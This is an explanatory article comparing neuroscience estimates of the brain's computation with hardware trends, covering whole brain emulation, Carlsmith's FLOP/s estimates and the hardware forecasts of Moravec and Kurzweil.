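# How Long Until Machines Match the Brain: Neuroscience, Engineering and the Competing Timelines

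## What would it mean for a machine to match a brain?

A machine could match the human brain in at least three senses, each with its own date. Brain-scale hardware is a computer whose speed and memory equal an estimate of what a human brain uses. Whole brain emulation is a working software copy of an entire brain, which behaves as the brain does because it runs the same processes. The copy can be of one individual or of a typical member of a species. Human-level AI performs the tasks people perform, by any method, though the exact definition varies between surveys of researchers.

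These goals only partly depend on one another. A faithful emulation of a human brain would do what a person does, so human-level AI cannot arrive later than such an emulation, if a running copy of a brain counts as AI. The emulation would also need roughly brain-scale hardware to run at normal speed. But brain-scale hardware can exist without running any intelligent program, and a program that does a lawyer's job need not contain anything resembling a nerve cell. Someone can therefore consistently expect the hardware this year, human-level AI in 2035 and a human emulation in 2070.

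Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a 2025 survey of brain emulation research, compares large language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) he wrote that these models, which learn to predict the next words of a text, had already overtaken people at many cognitive tasks but were still not digital brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer* he expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, and he does not think processor speed is the obstacle. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also estimated that human brain emulation was a few decades away, and that emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish was three to eight years away. Its article describes Schons's survey, so its estimate is not independent support for his.

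### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses push its voltage up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre to the synapses it forms on other cells. Models of energy use in rodent cortex, the brain's outer layer, assume an average of about four spikes per neuron per second. In the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, however, biologists think only a few neurons spike, and the rest pass on signals that rise and fall smoothly.

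Brains learn through plasticity, the changes that activity causes in synapses and neurons. According to the textbook rule, neurons that fire together wire together. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* describes a test of this rule on a large piece of mouse cortex. Neurons that respond to similar visual features often formed more connections with each other, even over long distances, but the rule held to varying degrees.

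A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. Researchers make one from dead tissue by cutting it into very thin slices, imaging every slice and tracing each neuron from image to image. The map shows the wiring at one moment. It does not directly show how strongly one neuron drove another in the living animal, or what learning would have changed the next day.

The table gives the sizes of four nervous systems that recur in the debate. The figures come from the website where Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) summarise their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

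| Species | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | no whole-brain count; about 500 million per cubic millimetre |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | no whole-brain count |

The worm's 300 neurons make up its whole nervous system, and only about half of them are in its head. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 139,255 neurons for the fly in the most recent version of the map it describes. The number of synapses in the fly is less certain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* puts it on the order of 100 million, twice the figure in the table, but this is an order-of-magnitude figure, not a count.

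The best available synapse count for humans is an inference. Schons mentions a simulation with 600 synapses per neuron and calls this five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron and between 260 and 520 trillion in the whole brain. The number of neurons grows roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, roughly 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The number of synapses grows even faster, since a worm neuron has about 20 on average and a fly neuron about 360.

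### Measuring computation

Anyone who compares hardware with brains needs a unit of work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 0.3 by 1.7. The total number of FLOP measures how much work a job took, such as training an AI model. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second, which measures how fast a machine is.

A model neuron with 1,000 synapses requires 2,000 operations per time step, because the computer multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its synapse and adds the product to a running total. If each step lasts one millisecond, simulating the neuron takes 2 million FLOP/s, or 120 million FLOP per minute. Real models perform somewhat more operations than this, but the result falls within the range Schons gives for a simple digital neuron, one to ten million operations per second. He adds that each such neuron occupies between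 1 and 100 kilobytes of memory. The amount of computation a whole human brain performs is harder to determine, and estimates differ widely.

Having enough hardware to simulate 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, is far from having a brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with that many neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to Schons, it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes of biological time took ten hours. Nobody knew how to connect the neurons, so the team largely guessed at the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show a single cell.

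### Simulation and emulation

Linking the neurons correctly matters because of the distinction between simulation and emulation, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025)* adopts from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. An emulation matches those outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a stated level of detail.

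The survey illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model can't do this because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

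Schons accepts that a language model imitates a person better the more of that person's writing and speech it receives, and a conversation might never reveal the difference on questions the data cover. The model and the person diverge on unfamiliar questions. This may not matter for human-level AI, because an employer who wants a contract drafted does not need the drafter to have a particular person's childhood memories. It matters a great deal to someone who hopes for a copy of an individual, and to a neuroscientist who wants to test a drug on a digital brain.

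Some writers use these words differently. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe whole brain emulation as a mechanistic simulation at the scale of the whole brain, which makes emulation one kind of simulation. Schons himself is inconsistent, denying in his essay that language models are brain simulators but telling the Allen Institute that in a sense they are. In both places his point is that language models do not share the brain's architecture, so the disagreement is about labels.

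A machine can also fall between the two poles. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019) describes SPAUN, a model with 6.5 million artificial neurons that recognises patterns, controls movement and reproduces some physiological measurements. It is more brain-like than a standard machine-learning system, whose designers do not try to copy the brain's connections or number of layers, but it is clearly not a copy of a brain.

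To set a threshold, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" in their survey. According to their website, such a model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons and take its wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome. It must also represent the diversity of cell types and run at the timescale of spikes. Each cell must be at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires but has no shape or internal structure.

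Definitions of "approximately all" vary. The website sets the threshold for a whole brain at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets it at 90% of neurons. A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 contains just over 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the 139,255 in the later map, so it meets the report's threshold but not the website's.

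More importantly, a model that clears this low bar may still match the animal poorly, because the authors treat accuracy as a separate measurement. The website's list of requirements also omits plasticity, so a model could qualify without being able to learn anything. Schons prefers a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. He asks for connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into several compartments, cells other than neurons, interacting chemical signals such as hormones, and a virtual body. A predicted date for "human brain emulation" could shift by many years depending on which of these lists the forecaster uses.

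### Basic science and engineering scale-up

Some of the remaining work is basic science, which means finding out how something functions when nobody yet knows what the answer will look like. Other work is engineering scale-up, which means making a known method cheaper, faster or larger. Projects usually involve both, but predicting a completion date is a very different problem for each.

The falling price of mapping neurons is an example of scale-up. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a summary of the survey, puts the cost per reconstructed neuron at an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. Researchers already knew what a reconstructed neuron was in 1986, and they have since become better at producing them.

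The same summary raises a question for basic science about which biological features a model must include to be faithful. Candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond). Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm's 300 neurons since 1986. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2023 study in which Randi and colleagues tested whether signals follow that wiring. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. Whether a faithful model of a larger brain must include all of that chemistry remains an open question.

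A forecaster can extrapolate the mapping cost because people have measured it more than once and the goal is a number on the same scale. There is no such record for the question of which features matter. Nobody can say that it is 40% answered, and a good experiment may lengthen the list of things to model. A forecaster can still ask experts or look at how long comparable puzzles took, but the resulting range will be wide and rest much more on judgement than on a trend.

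Scale-up is easier to extrapolate, but doing so is still risky. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards about $1 by 2030. The cost took nearly four decades to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving roughly every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, it would have to halve about every nine months. Better microscopes and tracing software may well achieve that, but it is much faster than the long-run average, and mouse neurons, which are larger and more intricate, still cost more than $1,000 each. Physical limits can also slow progress. The survey also predicts that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, however cheap the equipment becomes.

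How powerful brain-scale hardware must be depends on an unanswered scientific question, which is how much biological detail a faithful model needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives estimates of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for modelling one mouse neuron, using either point neurons or neurons with five compartments. If a faithful model also needs the chemistry inside each synapse, the machine must be larger still. We cannot work out how much larger from the long record of processor prices and speeds, even though that record makes brain-scale hardware look like the purest case of scale-up.

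## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Brains do not do arithmetic on real numbers, so nobody can count their FLOP as they would a chip's. Researchers instead ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do everything a brain does, given the right program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) finds a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, or ten trillion to a hundred quadrillion operations per second. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the figure.

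He compares the task to planning a bridge. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in an old bridge knows that 100,000 are enough for another like it, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, his figures are amounts of computation that should be enough, and the minimum could be well below all of them.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets each cell's signalling right can therefore leave out the rest of its chemistry. Most of the signalling that neuroscientists study passes through synapses, so the core of the estimate is a short product:

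FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a range that includes the 260 to 520 trillion inferred above from Schons. He uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Recordings from living animals mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and on one estimate more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith therefore relies more on estimates based on the brain's energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Using the four spikes per second that modellers assume for rodent cortex would raise the top of the range fourfold.

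The number of operations per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, each spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. But a spike acts through channels that open and close gradually, so modeling its effect takes more operations. In 2010, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations to model the response at each synapse over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith rounds this up to 100 to allow for complications he may have missed.

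The low end is then 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times higher. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10 to that difference. The number of operations per spike, the least well measured of the three inputs, contributes a factor of 100.

The formula also counts no operations for a synapse that is waiting for a spike. Many brain simulations do count them, as does the model neuron described earlier, which updates all 1,000 of its synapses every millisecond. At one operation per synapse per millisecond, the whole brain would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even without added complications. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem that better hardware or software could avoid, but he admits that his estimate depends heavily on the choice to count spikes.

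A neuron must also turn its inputs into a decision to fire. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, but a model may have to compute this decision at every time step, which makes up the difference. The cost depends on the model, as this table of Carlsmith's figures shows:

| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a unit common in AI that passes on its summed input if positive and otherwise outputs zero | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
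| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking neuron | 13 per ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks ion currents across the membrane, without dendrites | 120 per 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed cortical cell model | 10 million per ms | about 10²¹ |
| A detailed model of such a cortical cell | perhaps 10 billion per ms | perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith stops at the Hodgkin-Huxley row because he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even that model more detailed than necessary. Simpler models have done fairly well in tests. One review he cites found that they reproduced 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the bodies of cells in a dish, which bypasses any processing between the synapses and the cell body. A proper test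 would require recording all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain, which nobody can do yet.

He expects the same amount of computation to cover learning. Strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together might take three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI systems, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Structural changes are too slow to add much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or vanished over two weeks. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording objected that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses, in which case learning would require more computation.

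Carlsmith also considers signals outside the standard picture. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, a slow chemical messenger, so these signals add few events. Glial and other non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses roughly 3% of a neuron's energy. Carlsmith takes both facts as signs of a small computational load. His case is weaker for gap junctions, which are electrical links between cells. A model might update each one every millisecond, whereas an ordinary synapse receives perhaps one spike a second. Gap junctions would then have to be about a thousand times rarer than synapses for their computational load to be minor. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary.

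### Scaling up from a machine that does part of the job

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, estimate how much computation the computer needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. The retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye, is the classic choice because its inputs and outputs are known. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion. He estimated 100 calculations per detection and ten detections a second for each of a million output fibres, which makes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

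But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. These figures depend heavily on how many cells share a network. One network, trained on salamander retinas, needs about 2 billion FLOP/s per output cell when it predicts the handful of cells in a typical experiment. If the same network served 2,500 cells, it would need about 10 million FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith uses this lower number but is not sure it is right.

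In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he applies the same approach to the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this by 100, to 10¹² FLOP/s, because the classifier still makes mistakes that people don't. It also assumes that classification occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing by that share of neurons gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His less and more demanding assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

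The agreement gives the mechanistic range only limited support, because nobody knows what share of the visual cortex does anything resembling image classification, and Carlsmith calls his values for the two adjustable inputs "very made-up". He treats the result as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computation a computer could do with that power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so according to Carlsmith, an ideal computer on the brain's power supply could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit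 numbers, or about 10¹⁹ if it used today's multiplier designs.

This would settle the upper limit if brains computed with ordinary FLOP, but they may not. In theory, a system can perform arbitrarily complex computations while erasing very few bits, and a brain that did so could exceed the limit. Several experts told Carlsmith that real neurons are far less efficient than this. He finds that persuasive, but it doesn't follow from Landauer's principle alone.

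The last method estimates the brain's computing power from the rate at which information moves around it. Processors sit idle while they wait for data, so a well-designed system should have computing power in proportion to its communication capacity. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain performs between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they achieved on a comparable test. At that ratio, the brain would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

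Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He judged the chip's communication capacity to be at least comparable to the brain's, which suggests that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100 because they use the ratios of computation to communication in different machines, and there is no particular reason for the brain's ratio to match either. Carlsmith did not vet these figures and gives them little weight.

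### Why 10¹⁵ might be enough

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁵ is the middle of his mechanistic range. It is also roughly the computation needed to simulate the brain's neurons with the Izhikevich model, which he considers a decent default because it reproduces many kinds of firing with little computation.

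He also finds the reasons to lower the estimate stronger than the reasons to raise it. Someone who didn't know how the V100 chip works might estimate its power by counting one operation per transistor per clock tick. With about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and 10⁹ ticks a second, that gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip delivers. Estimates based on counting synapses may be too high for the same reason. Brains also seem to use many unreliable cells for one job. One study he cites suggests that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A digital computer doesn't have this unreliability, so it might store those ten numbers directly.

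These arguments suggest a direction but not an amount. Carlsmith concedes that counting the chip's transistors does not reveal that the right answer for it is 10¹⁴. He also warns that his choice of interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. The 10¹⁵ estimate is therefore Carlsmith's own careful judgement after hearing a range of experts, who have no consensus.

### Does a single neuron need a deep network?

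The most serious argument for higher figures concerns dendrites, the branching fibres that hold most of a neuron's synapses. A dendrite can combine nearby inputs in ways other than simple addition, and can even produce its own spikes. Simple models leave this out because they treat dendrites as wires. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike at each synapse to cover such effects, which gave an upper estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations a second. In 2015 Tim Dettmers included computation in dendrites and other neural mechanisms and estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

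Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers at the time, replied with an argument based on the shape of the cell. He counted each addition as one operation and each non-linear step, meaning one whose output is not proportional to its input, as ten. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step then needs 1,010 operations. If the neuron has ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches join like those of a tree, there cannot be more of these steps than inputs, so the number of operations can grow by a factor of 11 at most.

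The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not convinced, and Carlsmith himself points out a gap in the argument. It compares the operations needed per time step, counting every input at every step. In Carlsmith's own accounting, however, a neuron with 1,000 synapses and one spike per synapse per second receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one operation. If 100 branches must then each do a calculation every millisecond, the neuron's total rises by a factor of 100 or more. Even so, 100 branches doing ten operations each per millisecond in 10¹¹ neurons come to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would rule out the bottom of Carlsmith's range but not exceed the top.

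In a 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Carlsmith calculates that this network needs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

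Most of the difficulty came from the currents through NMDA receptors, which last a long time and depend on the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed these currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell model. This makes the finding more credible, since it ties the complexity to a known biological mechanism rather than to a general difficulty in imitating cell models.

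However, there are good reasons not to treat 2 × 10²¹ as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound and expect that a smaller one might be enough. They also required millisecond precision, and nobody has shown that the brain's performance depends on it. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variance in another detailed pyramidal-cell model using a network with only two layers. Carlsmith adds that even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, it doesn't follow that the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

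Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to train a real pyramidal neuron to do something their network could do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be powerful evidence that one cell does the work of a deep network, but Christiano was very sceptical that it would succeed. Carlsmith still regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require. This seems right, because the existing results show how hard a neuron is to predict, but not how much of that complexity the brain uses.

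### Matching performance and copying biology

All of these estimates concern what a brain can do, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that let the brain do it. A program might match a neural circuit's performance without emulating the circuit. For example, about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives generate rhythms that control its muscles, and Carlsmith suggests that a program could produce such rhythms without modelling any neurons. In locusts, the dendrites and body of one neuron seem to detect an approaching object by computing logarithms, adding and multiplying, which a computer can do directly.

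The shortcut can also omit biology that the task requires. Eve Marder, who studies the crustacean circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological machinery helps it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models fail to capture. If the task includes those transitions, some of the biology that seemed superfluous is necessary to perform it.

The cost of emulation therefore varies with the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave these figures for a human brain, as Carlsmith reports them:

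| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, as an analogue network | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| Metabolome (the small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These estimates are rough. The entry for spiking networks doesn't fit the method used for the other rows, which would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ components, each performing ten operations a thousand times a second). In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most respondents placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

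More recent figures for simple emulations fall near the lower end. If simulating a human neuron takes as much computation as simulating a mouse neuron does in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, simulating all 86 billion would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which overlaps the upper part of Carlsmith's range. A minimal emulation might therefore need little more computing speed than a machine that only matches human performance.

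Memory may be a bigger hardware problem than speed. Schons's figure of 1 to 100 kilobytes per simple neuron implies between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes for a human brain. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that storing the synaptic strengths in his own large simulation would take 10 petabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, so a machine that reaches his FLOP/s figure could still fail to run the program.

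### The missing program

Each estimate also assumes that someone has the right software. A FLOP/s figure describes the computation needed to run a program that performs like a brain, but doesn't show how to write one or whether anyone can. In machine learning, training produces the program and takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but needed about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system might therefore be much too slow to train it, and even ample training computation would not guarantee the right abilities.

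We can learn little from the hardware figure, as the example of the worm *C. elegans* illustrates. Modelling each of its 302 neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take under 400 million FLOP/s at the rate in the table above, and a single V100 could supply more than 200,000 times that. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on the worm simulation project OpenWorm, told Open Philanthropy that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that models could reproduce specific behaviours of the worm by 2025, but that the field's models were still severely short of data.

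## Has computer hardware reached the scale of a human brain?

The largest supercomputers passed most estimates of the brain's computing speed years ago. According to Health Tech World's *Massive virtual brain allows researchers to study disease like never before*, Japan's Fugaku performs more than 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, four times the top of Carlsmith's main range. But hardware is further behind on cost and memory speed. The best-known forecasters were asking when that much computing power would be cheap, and emulating a brain requires fast memory as well as fast arithmetic.

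### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) asked when the brain's computing power would cost $1,000, reasoning that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do one person's work. He scaled up his estimate for the retina 100,000-fold, based on the brain's larger volume, to get 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second). He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total.

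In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his forecasts had changed. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹² operations per second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough of the new single-chip computers to match it in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10¹³, and he expected a $10,000 machine to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and lowered the machine's price to $1,000, but the predicted date barely changed because the cost of computing had been falling faster than before.

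If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 21 months, roughly the pace of recent decades, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date when a given budget can match it by less than six years. Carlsmith's whole range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, corresponds to about 23 years.

Moravec's 1998 forecast also allowed for much slower progress than the trend he described. By his account, AI programs then had about 500 MIPS of computing power, and the figure was doubling every year. At that pace they would have reached 100 million MIPS around 2016. Progress was slower, but in January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Nvidia rates it at roughly 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Moravec was also right that the supercomputers of 2008 would be more than powerful enough.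 That year, IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The match is less close than the card's rated speed suggests, because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it does thousands of similar calculations at once. Moravec wanted a computer that could run any program at full speed. He rated IBM's chess machine Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but at only 1,000 MIPS for general work. The card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than his figure of 100 terabytes.

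Moravec had in mind efficient programs that would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He wasn't predicting a computer that could emulate a brain. In his estimate, he allowed each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil set a higher target and an earlier date. In 1999 he forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, according to the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019). In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he gave the same figure for the brain but predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by around 2020. He also said that processing power was necessary but not sufficient, and that software mattered more.

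The 1999 forecast failed, as the blog post concludes, but part of the post's argument is wrong. It treats a processor with a 3.2 gigahertz clock as doing about 3 billion operations per second, although such chips do many operations per clock tick. The post also cites an Apple iMac Pro, which does support its conclusion. That computer ran at 11 trillion FLOP/s, about 1,800 times too slow to meet the forecast, and cost more than $10,000, well over the forecast's $4,000 (about $6,000 after inflation).

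Kurzweil explained his reasoning in an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He assumed that better computers help engineers to design still better ones, which gives exponential growth, and that spending on computing grows exponentially as well. The growth rate itself therefore rises. He fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

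log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000, 10¹⁶ (his new estimate for the brain) for 2023, and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 provided about 5 × 10¹³ for each $1,000, about a thousandth of the formula's value for 2025. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have had to double about every 12 months to follow the curve from 2000 to 2025. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, it doubled about every 21 months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ around 2038.

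Nvidia advertises a much higher figure for the card's least precise arithmetic, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but this is only a third of Kurzweil's target at twice his price. The main text of his book was more cautious than its appendix. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the appendix's formula gives more than 10¹⁸ for 2030.

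| Forecast | Estimate for the brain | Price | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ per second, 100 terabytes | $1,000 | before 2030 | Speed roughly reached in 2025, memory not |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | $4,000 | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ per second | $1,000 | about 2023 | Missed |

Much of the difference between the two men comes from how they rounded. In an interview on the website of a later book, *About The Author*, Kurzweil says he derived about 10¹⁴ in 2005 but used a range up to 10¹⁶ to be conservative. If he had kept to 10¹⁴, his formula would have given a date around 2017, about eight years too early.

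### How many chips would a brain need?

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one such chip can do enough arithmetic to match a human brain, given the right program. However, it reaches that speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, as most AI programs do. Brain simulations are too irregular for this, because each neuron connects to its own small set of others scattered across the network. The relevant speed for them is the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate, 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The first two rows of this table use the faster rate and the others the slower one.

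| Task | FLOP/s | H100 chips, counting arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's performance (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Match the brain's performance (top of his main range) | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Run a simple emulation, scaled up from mouse neurons | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 450 to 4,500 |
| Model the main non-linear effects in every neuron and connection (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁹ | 150,000 |
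| Model every neuron in five compartments and update every synapse at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 210,000 |

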